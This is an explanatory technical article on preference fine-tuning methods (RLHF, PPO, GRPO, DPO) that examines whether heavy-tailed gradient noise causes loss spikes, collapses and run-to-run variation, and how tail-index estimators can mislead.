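# Heavy-tailed gradient noise and the reliability of preference fine-tuning

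## Preference fine-tuning and the sources of its randomness

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model using judgments that one response is better than another. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and it gives chat assistants much of their tone, helpfulness and caution. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative that needs no reinforcement learning.

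All of these methods change the model in many small steps, and the direction of each step is noisy because it is computed from a small random sample of data. Some runs show a loss spike, a sudden large rise in the training loss that usually passes. Others collapse, meaning that the model loses reward or capability and does not recover it. Two runs of the same recipe can also produce models that behave differently, even when only the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) differs. A candidate explanation for all three problems is that the gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that it includes rare draws far larger than the typical draw, and that these rare draws cause the problems.

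### The training pipeline

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, which it trained in the three steps described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022): supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, as the language model in training is usually called. The policy is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, and developers measure how far the policy drifts from it.

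Next, a model produces two responses to a prompt, and a labeler, human or AI, marks the better one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), InstructGPT used about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs. It also added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and no human preferences are used. This kind of training shares its algorithms with RLHF, and many experiments on those algorithms use it because mathematics answers are easy to check.

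**The reward model.** To turn comparisons into a training signal, developers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\phi$ stands for its parameters. The Bradley-Terry model of preferences converts a difference in scores into a probability that one response beats the other, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's actual choice:

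$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability or the loss.

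**PPO and GRPO.** The reinforcement-learning step looks for a policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that scores well without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions over responses differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*), and it discourages the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

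Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this step. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of tokens that did better than a baseline. Sampling is expensive, so developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch, and by the second step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this and limits how far the update can go by maximizing

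$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The importance ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the sampled token $y_t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that sampled it, both given the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the token scored than the baseline. The clip function limits the ratio to the interval $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives 0.1 or 0.2 as typical values of $\varepsilon$.

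With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, because the objective is flat beyond that point. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio drops below 0.8. In every other case the unclipped update applies, even for a token with a negative advantage whose ratio is far above 1.2.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network about as large as the policy that predicts the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

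$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The method keeps the clipped objective, averages it over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and adds the KL penalty directly to the loss.

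The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch. With a single update, the current and old policies are the same, so every ratio should equal 1 and the clip should never take effect. In practice, generation and training often run on different software, as in the large mathematics experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same weights, which is called the training-inference mismatch.

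**DPO.** Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

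where $\pi_r$ is that best policy. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi_r$ leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

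The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less.

The loss falls as the policy's probability for the preferred response rises relative to that for the rejected one, compared with the same ratio under the reference model. Each log-ratio is a sum over a response's tokens, so some recipes divide it by the response's length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, does this and sets $\beta=5$, while the DPO baseline in *GAW-PO* (2026) has $\beta=0.1$. Values of $\beta$ are not comparable between the length-normalized and unnormalized losses.

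### Gradient noise and the optimizer

In each case training lowers some loss $L(\theta)$ (for PPO and GRPO, the objective with its sign reversed) by following its gradient, the vector of its slopes with respect to every parameter. Computing that gradient over all the data at each step would cost too much. Developers use a random minibatch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $B$ examples instead:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)=\nabla L(\theta_t)+\xi_t$$

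Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\theta_t$ is the parameters at step $t$. The gradient noise $\xi_t$ is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full-data gradient at the same parameters. If single-example gradients have finite variance, the typical size of the noise falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$, so quadrupling the batch size $B$ halves it. The tail index measures a separate property of the noise, namely how quickly extreme draws become rarer as their size grows.

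Fine-tuning uses smaller batches than pretraining. Each pretraining step for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. According to Lambert, each post-training step used only 256 prompts, which did not fill their rows. The Olmo 3 DPO runs used batches of 128.

The definition of the full-data gradient depends on the method. For DPO, it is an average over a fixed set of pairs. For PPO and GRPO, it is an average over all prompts and every response the policy might have written, so randomness in sampling responses is part of the noise. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that GRPO also estimates its baseline from a group of $G$ responses, which adds an error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{G}$. Labeling errors differ from sampling noise because they distort the full-data gradient too, so a larger batch does not remove them.

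Developers rarely apply $g_t$ directly. The usual optimizer is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\delta},\qquad m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\quad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Here $m_t$ and $v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, kept separately for each parameter. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, often 0.9 and 0.999, are unrelated to the $\beta$ of DPO. Because of the division, the size of a step depends on how large the gradient is relative to recent ones, so multiplying every gradient in a run by ten would leave the steps almost unchanged.

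Before Adam sees the gradient, most recipes clip it:

$$g_t \leftarrow g_t\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm (its overall length) exceeds a threshold $c$ to length $c$ and keeps its direction. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of a small OLMo 2 model, lists $c=1.0$ for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. At that threshold, clipping multiplies a batch gradient of norm 50 by 1/50. The clip in PPO is a different operation, which acts on the importance ratio of a single token.

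### What differs between two runs of one recipe

A recipe fixes the data, the starting model, the loss and settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), the best and worst combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for a 4-billion-parameter model ended about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model would win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's total gain over supervised fine-tuning was only 176 points. So comparing runs tells us about randomness only when all their settings match, and even then several things can still vary.

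*Data order.* The seed shuffles the dataset, which decides which examples share a minibatch and when the model meets them.

Newly added weights are one source of randomness. Many developers train adapters instead of the whole model. LoRA, the common kind, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small matrices, one of which starts out random. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed controls only that matrix's starting values and the data order. The retraining experiment in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) also let dropout vary, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Full fine-tuning has no adapter to initialize, but a new reward model still needs a new scoring layer.

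*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effects of initialization and data order separately when pretraining a 300-million-parameter model, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to show which source matters more, but varying either one alone seems to produce most of the spread seen when both vary.

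PPO and GRPO train on randomly sampled responses. One different token can change the rest of a response, and therefore its reward and the gradient. The same seed often controls both the sampling and the order of prompts, as in the GRPO runs of *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026). The three GRPO runs in *WinDOM* (2026) started from byte-identical weights and differed only in the random generators for the optimizer, the data sampler and the responses. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't sample responses during training, so it lacks this source of randomness.

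Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.0.

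Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into blocks, and the way they split them affects rounding. The split depends on the hardware and on how much work arrives together. The same prompt can therefore get different probabilities depending on which other requests share its batch, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Software that removes this batch effect can still round differently on another GPU architecture, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

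Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues had models always pick the most probable token, which should remove all randomness, and varied only the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. Across the twelve combinations of these settings, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. They measured only text generation, but PPO and GRPO train on generated text.

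Fine-tuning runs with the same seed can still differ because of rounding. The runs in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) were not bit-for-bit reproducible at a fixed seed until the experimenters switched on deterministic computation. *LODESTAR* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much reruns vary in a small reinforcement-learning setup. Rerunning one seed moved the average score by 0.0010, through rounding, response sampling and the placement of reward computations, while the standard deviation across three training-data seeds was 0.0054.

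Only some of these sources are strictly gradient noise. Data order, dropout and sampled responses change the draws of $\xi_t$. A new adapter changes where the run starts, and rounding slightly changes the arithmetic. Both then change the noise indirectly by putting the run on a different path.

### The explanation as a chain

The heavy-tail explanation makes four claims, each resting on the one before:

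1. Gradient noise in preference fine-tuning is heavy-tailed.
2. Its extreme draws cause loss spikes and collapses.
3. Those extreme draws also make runs of the same recipe end in different behavior.
4. One run therefore says little about the recipe, and other people will find it hard to reproduce or verify.

The fourth claim matters in practice because developers seldom release a model from an average run. Lambert advises them to run their best settings with several seeds to get the strongest model, so a safety evaluation of the released model may reflect one favorable run.

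The chain of claims could fail at more than one step. Gradients might have heavy tails that clipping makes harmless. A run might spike, recover and end up behaving much as it would have without the spike. Runs with different seeds might end far apart without ever having an extreme gradient, in which case the fourth claim would hold for a reason unrelated to heavy tails.

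## What it means for gradient noise to be heavy-tailed

Researchers use "heavy-tailed" for several different properties, and a study can find one of them in data that lack the others. Without a definition, it is hard to judge the first claim in the chain, that gradient noise in preference fine-tuning is heavy-tailed.

### Power-law tails

In the strict sense, a random quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if it has a power-law tail, meaning that for large $t$

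$$\Pr(|X|>t)\approx c\,t^{-\alpha}$$

for some positive constant $c$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, use this definition, and so do Lehman Pavasovic, Durmus and Simsekli (2023), in *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At an index of 1.5, draws beyond $10t$ are about 32 times rarer than draws beyond $t$, and the same factor applies to every further tenfold increase. A Gaussian (bell-curve) variable exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 draws and thirty standard deviations practically never.

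The $r$-th moment of $X$, which is the average of $|X|^r$, is finite only if $r$ is smaller than $\alpha$. The index therefore decides which ordinary summaries exist:

| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | does not exist | does not exist | does not exist |
| above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite | does not exist |
| above 2, up to 4 | finite | finite | infinite |
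| above 4 | finite | finite | finite |

Much of the work on gradient noise assumes one particular family of distributions. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, modeled each coordinate of the noise as symmetric alpha-stable. These distributions mostly have no simple density formula, so statisticians define them through an average of complex exponentials:

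$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{i\omega X}\big]=e^{-|\sigma\omega|^{\alpha}},\qquad 0<\alpha\le 2$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale. When $\alpha$ is below 2, it is the tail index defined above. When $\alpha$ is exactly 2, the formula gives a Gaussian, which has no power-law tail and has finite moments of every order. The variance is therefore finite at an alpha-stable index of 2, although it is infinite for a power-law tail with index 2.

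Alpha-stable distributions matter because they approximate the sums of many independent draws. If the draws have finite variance, their sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If they have a power-law tail with index $\alpha$ below 2, their sum is approximately alpha-stable with the same index, by a generalized version of the theorem. The typical size of a sum of $n$ draws then grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$, and for $\alpha$ above 1 the error of their average falls as $n^{1/\alpha-1}$.

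With a tail index of 1.5, the typical error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the batch size. Making the batch 64 times larger therefore cuts the error 4-fold, compared with 8-fold if the variance were finite. An 8-fold cut requires a batch 512 times larger. With an index of 1.2, making the batch 64 times larger only halves the error.

### The weaker assumption in optimization theory

Theorems about training under heavy-tailed noise rarely assume a power law. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, assume only that at every parameter setting the noise $\xi$ satisfies

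$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\xi\|^p\big]\le\sigma^p\qquad\text{for some } p\in(1,2]$$

and call the noise heavy-tailed when $p$ is below 2. At $p=2$ this is the usual assumption of bounded variance. The condition remains current: *Open Problem* (2026), which asks whether AdamW is effective under heavy-tailed noise, discusses convergence rates for the same range of $p$.

The assumption limits how heavy the tail can be. By Markov's inequality, the probability of noise larger than $t$ is at most $(\sigma/t)^p$. Noise with a much lighter tail also satisfies the assumption, and Gaussian noise does so for every $p$ in the range. A theorem that assumes $p=1.5$ is therefore not evidence that real gradients have infinite variance.

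Zhang and colleagues also proved that the slow convergence in the example above affects every method, not just averaging. Given only a bounded 1.5th moment, no method of processing $n$ noisy gradients can guarantee an expected squared error that falls faster than $n^{-2/3}$, which corresponds to an error of $n^{-1/3}$. Their proof uses a gradient that is almost always ordinary but very rarely takes a huge jump. The jumps are large enough to shift the mean but too rare for a learner to estimate their frequency from a modest sample.

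A bound can also fail because the noise grows as the parameters move. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, let the ceiling rise with the distance from a chosen point $\theta_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\xi(\theta)\|^p\big]\le a\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^p+b$$

They cite Bayesian linear regression, where the variance of minibatch noise can grow with the square of the distance from the best fit. The variance is finite at every point, but no single number bounds it everywhere. This growth is a separate problem from heavy tails at a fixed point, and the condition allows for both.

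### High kurtosis and the log-normal

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian, and a higher value usually means that outliers account for more of the spread. A high kurtosis does not imply a power-law tail. The exponential distribution, for example, has a kurtosis of 9, but all its moments are finite. Garg and colleagues nonetheless list the exponential among fat-tailed distributions, which is looser than their own definition of the term.

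The log-normal distribution is harder to tell apart from a power law. It is the distribution of $e^{sZ}$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian, and it arises when many independent positive factors multiply. Its $r$-th moment is $e^{r^2s^2/2}$, which is finite for every $r$. But with $s=1$ its kurtosis is about 114, and with $s=2$ about one draw in a thousand is more than 480 times the median. Such noise could disrupt a training run as badly as power-law noise would, but its variance is finite, so the usual square-root rule holds once batches are large enough.

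### Three claims about three different things

Even with the strict definition, it matters which numbers have the tail. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, keep these apart with a matrix. They freeze a model, draw $T$ minibatches and record the gradient from each one as a column:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix} g_{1,1} & g_{1,2} & \cdots & g_{1,T}\\ g_{2,1} & g_{2,2} & \cdots & g_{2,T}\\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots\\ g_{d,1} & g_{d,2} & \cdots & g_{d,T}\end{pmatrix}$$

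Each row is one coordinate of the gradient, the slope for one of the model's $d$ parameters, and each column is one iteration. Because the model never updates, every column estimates the same full-data gradient.

Each column holds the coordinates of one gradient. If those coordinates are heavy-tailed, a few parameters have far larger slopes than the rest. This doesn't show how the gradient would change with a different minibatch.

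Each row shows how one gradient coordinate varies between minibatches at fixed parameters. Subtracting the row's mean leaves the gradient noise defined earlier. Subtracting the mean column from every column and taking the norm of each result, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives one noise size per minibatch. Only tails measured in one of these two ways are evidence for or against the first claim in the chain.

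Some studies instead examine the parameter values that training visits. The matrix does not include these values because its parameters are fixed. Training can give the parameters a power-law tail even when the data are Gaussian, so heavy-tailed parameters do not imply heavy-tailed gradient noise.

Xie and colleagues tested rows and columns separately on LeNet, a small image classifier. In an untrained network with 62,006 parameters, 82% of the columns and none of the rows were compatible with a power law, while 67% of the rows were compatible with a Gaussian. "Compatible" means only that a statistical test failed to reject that distribution. The experiment shows that a model can have heavy-tailed columns without heavy-tailed rows, but Xie and colleagues left large Transformer models to future work. Zhang and colleagues saw the same split in AlexNet, another image classifier, where noise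 norms looked Gaussian across minibatches but the coordinates within a single minibatch looked heavy-tailed.

Xie and colleagues attribute the heavy columns to unequal variances. A small example shows how that works. Take two equally large groups of coordinates, all Gaussian with mean zero, and let the variance be 1 in one group and 100 in the other. The pooled variance is $(1+100)/2=50.5$. A Gaussian's fourth moment is three times its squared variance, so the pooled fourth moment is $(3+30{,}000)/2=15{,}001.5$, and the kurtosis is

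$$\frac{15{,}001.5}{50.5^2}\approx 5.9$$

instead of 3, although no coordinate is heavy-tailed. With a wide enough spread of variances, the pool can have an exact power-law tail. Student's $t$ distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, is just such a mixture of Gaussians.

Rows can also look heavy-tailed when columns look light-tailed. Suppose the entire gradient is multiplied by 1,000 on one minibatch in a thousand. The relative sizes of the coordinates within each column stay the same, so the columns look as light-tailed as before, but every row now contains enormous outliers.

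Papers often conflate these claims. *Open Problem* calls heavy-tailed gradient noise "ubiquitous" and cites a group of studies that measured different things. One pooled coordinates with minibatches, another measured noise norms across minibatches, and a third studied the distribution of the parameters. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), which studies an optimizer that updates whole weight matrices, distinguishes the claims more carefully. It estimates a tail index from pooled gradient coordinates, labels the result "descriptive", and measures the moment of the minibatch noise separately.

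The gradient norms logged during a real training run also reflect more than gradient noise. The parameters change at each step, and the full-data gradient and the scale of the noise change with them. Zhang and colleagues found that the noise in BERT, an early language model, became more concentrated as training went on. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), the noise of a small language model grew in proportion to its gradient. Pooling steps with different noise scales can create outliers, just as pooling coordinates with different variances can.

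### Can a finite dataset give infinite variance?

Gradient noise in a DPO run cannot literally be heavy-tailed when the parameters are fixed at finite values. The dataset contains a finite number of preference pairs, and each has a gradient of finite length. Let $M$ be the largest of these lengths. No minibatch average can be longer than $M$, so the variance of the noise is at most $M^2$, and the noise is never larger than $2M$.

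PPO and GRPO sample new responses, but the vocabulary is finite and developers cap the response length. The number of possible responses is therefore finite too, and the same argument applies. (It does not apply to robot controllers with continuous actions, which Garg and colleagues studied.)

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, raise a more general version of this objection. They follow the variance forward and backward through the layers of a network and show that it stays finite at every step if the data have a finite fourth moment, as any finite dataset does. The ordinary central limit theorem then applies, and they conclude that the heavy tails in earlier studies came from minibatches too small for the noise to become Gaussian.

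How large is large enough? They use the Berry-Esseen theorem, which limits the gap between the distribution of a standardized average and a Gaussian. Combined with their bound on the third moment, it gives, for a single coordinate,

$$\text{largest gap in cumulative probability}\;\le\; A_0\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{B}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the single-example gradient noise, $B$ is the batch size and $A_0$ is a constant slightly below one half. If the kurtosis is a thousand times higher, the same guarantee needs a batch a thousand times larger.

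This objection rules out an exact power law, but it does not show that the variance is small enough, or easy enough to estimate, to be useful during training. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this, writing that even a finite variance "might be too large to be practically useful".

Suppose the gradient noise from a single example has a random sign and a size between 1 and one million that follows a power law with index 1.5. Its variance is finite, at about 3,000, but half of it comes from draws above 250,000, which occur less than once in a hundred million draws. In 1,000 draws, the largest is typically around 100, and the sample variance is likely to be around 30. The kurtosis is about 67 million, so the Berry-Esseen bound is uninformative until the batch size reaches the tens of millions, whereas the DPO runs for Olmo 3 used batches of 128.

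Over any realistic number of draws, this noise behaves as if its variance were infinite, because the power law holds across the range of sizes that occur in a run and the cutoff lies beyond it. The measured variance keeps climbing as more draws come in, and averaging $n$ draws reduces the error at roughly the slow $n^{-1/3}$ rate. Plotting the measured variance against the number of draws is a direct check for this behavior. When Zhang and colleagues did this at fixed parameters, the curve leveled off for an image classifier but not for BERT, even after nearly ten million samples.

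This defense needs some adjustment for DPO. One pass over the dataset uses every pair, so training doesn't miss any the way it would miss a one-in-a-hundred-million draw. "Infinite variance" then has to describe the process that produced the dataset. It means that a handful of pairs supply much of the variance, and that a larger dataset from the same source would probably contain even more extreme ones.

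Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues proved that the distribution of parameter values reached in training has a tail that comes closer to a power law as the dataset grows. With finite data, all the moments can be finite, so the tail is generally not an exact power law. For linear regression on Gaussian data, the discrepancy shrinks as one over the square root of the number of data points. They did not prove the same for minibatch noise.

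### How the estimators mislead

Estimating a tail index from a finite sample is difficult even with the right row of the matrix, and every common method can falsely indicate heavy tails.

**The alpha-stable estimator.** Şimşekli and colleagues used a method that relies on how fast sums grow. It splits the data into blocks of $K_1$ numbers, adds up each block to get a sum $Y$, and compares the sums with the individual values:

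$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha}=\frac{\text{mean of }\log|Y|-\text{mean of }\log|X|}{\log K_1}$$

A sum of 100 Gaussian values is typically 10 times as large as one value. The formula gives the reciprocal of the index, $\log 10/\log 100=1/2$, so the estimated index is 2. If the sum is typically 100 times as large as one value, the estimate is 1.

The method assumes independent samples from one symmetric alpha-stable distribution with a single scale. Şimşekli and colleagues applied it to the noise from all coordinates and minibatches, joined into one long vector, so unequal variances break the assumption. For an even mix of the two earlier Gaussian groups, with variances 1 and 100, the estimator returns about 1.48 with blocks of 100, which would mean infinite variance. The error shrinks very slowly as the blocks grow, and blocks of 10,000 still give 1.70. Garg and colleagues found a similar failure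 with low-rank Gaussian noise, which varies in only a few directions. The estimate was 1.1 when it should have been 2.

Unequal variances may also explain why larger minibatches hardly changed the estimated index, which Şimşekli and colleagues found remarkable. A larger batch shrinks the noise in every coordinate by the same factor, so the ratios between coordinates stay the same, as does the false estimate of 1.48. Xie and colleagues did find that the noise along the rows of their matrix became more Gaussian as the batch grew.

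Şimşekli and colleagues found the estimator accurate on simulated alpha-stable data, but all those draws had the same scale. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* still uses their procedure to estimate the index from noise sampled across minibatches. The estimator can also miss real power laws. Sums of draws with a tail index of 3 grow like Gaussian sums, so the estimate approaches 2 in both cases.

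**The Hill estimator.** This older method uses only the largest values. With the sizes sorted so that $X_{(1)}$ is the largest, it averages how far the top $k$ lie above the next one on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}$$

The Hill estimator calculates a tail index from the $k$ largest values in a sample. It makes no assumption about the middle of the distribution, but the researcher has to choose $k$, and it gives an index even if the tail doesn't follow a power law. For a large sample from a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has standard deviation $s=2$, the top 2.3% of values give an index of about 1.3, the top 0.13% give about 1.8, and the top 0.003% give a value above 2. Since an index below 2 implies infinite variance, a researcher with a few thousand gradients would probably report infinite variance for a distribution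 whose moments are all finite. A steady rise in the estimate as $k$ shrinks suggests that the tail isn't a power law, but it takes a lot of data to see.

Hill's method can also overestimate the tail index. Şimşekli and colleagues cite evidence that it and similar estimators can fail on alpha-stable data. When the true index is slightly below 2, the power-law part of the distribution begins so far out that a modest sample contains few points from it, and the estimate can be well above 2.

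Garg and colleagues preferred kurtosis because it doesn't require the distribution to be symmetric or alpha-stable. But if the tail index is 4 or below, the true kurtosis has no finite value. The sample kurtosis is always finite, and in their simulations with an index of 2 it kept rising with the sample size. They calculated each estimate from 64 samples, which limits it to about 62, however extreme the largest sample is. Comparing estimates at the same sample size, as they did, can still reveal a trend, but it can't show whether the variance is finite.

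Their samples were also gradients of single examples, whereas an optimizer uses the average over a minibatch. If the noise in one coordinate has finite kurtosis and the examples are independent, averaging over $B$ examples divides the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) by $B$. A single-example kurtosis of 62 then falls to 3.9 in a batch of 64.

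## How heavy the measured tails are

Since 2019, researchers have measured gradient tails in image classifiers, in language models during pretraining, and in ordinary fine-tuning. Published tail indices range from about 0.4, at which even the mean does not exist, to 2. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things, and some comes from fitting methods that allow only heavy-tailed answers.

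### Image classifiers

Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three standard sets of small labeled images. They varied the network size, loss function and batch size. Their estimates of the tail index were far below 2 in every configuration, and larger batches barely changed them. In almost every configuration, the index fell quickly at the start of training, and accuracy jumped around the time the index reached its lowest value.

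They wanted to explain why stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the minibatch gradient without Adam's rescaling, seems to end up in wide valleys of the loss rather than narrow ones. Under Gaussian noise, a run has to climb out of a valley, which takes time that grows exponentially with the height of the valley's wall. Under alpha-stable noise with an index below 2, a single large draw can carry the run over the wall, so the escape time depends mainly on the valley's width. The run would then leave narrow valleys quickly and stay in wide ones. This is an early version of the idea that rare draws decide where a run ends up, and it depends on the noise actually jumping from one minibatch to the next.

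Xie and colleagues replied with formal tests on frozen models. They used batches of 100 and tested LeNet before and after training. The table gives the share of gradients that passed each test, first across the coordinates of a single gradient and then across minibatches for a single parameter.

| LeNet on | State | Across coordinates: power law | Across coordinates: Gaussian | Across minibatches: power law | Across minibatches: Gaussian |
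|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | untrained | 76.6% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 65.1% |
| MNIST | trained | 60.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | untrained | 81.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained | 69.2% | 0% | 0% | 56.6% |

Across minibatches, the power-law fits failed by a wide margin. The test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, and it rejects the power law when that gap exceeds 0.043. For the untrained network on CIFAR-10, the gap across minibatches averaged 0.574. A small fully connected network and ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, showed the same pattern.

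If the noise in every parameter were Gaussian, a Gaussianity test at the 5% level would reject about 5% of the parameters, but it rejected a third or more. Larger batches raised the share that passed, but even at a batch size of 1,000 it stayed well short of 95%. The share passing the power-law test stayed near zero, even at small batch sizes. So a sizable minority of parameters have noise that is neither Gaussian nor a clean power law, and could be something like log-normal. The tests used about 5,000 minibatches per model, so they could easily miss an event that happens once in 50,000.

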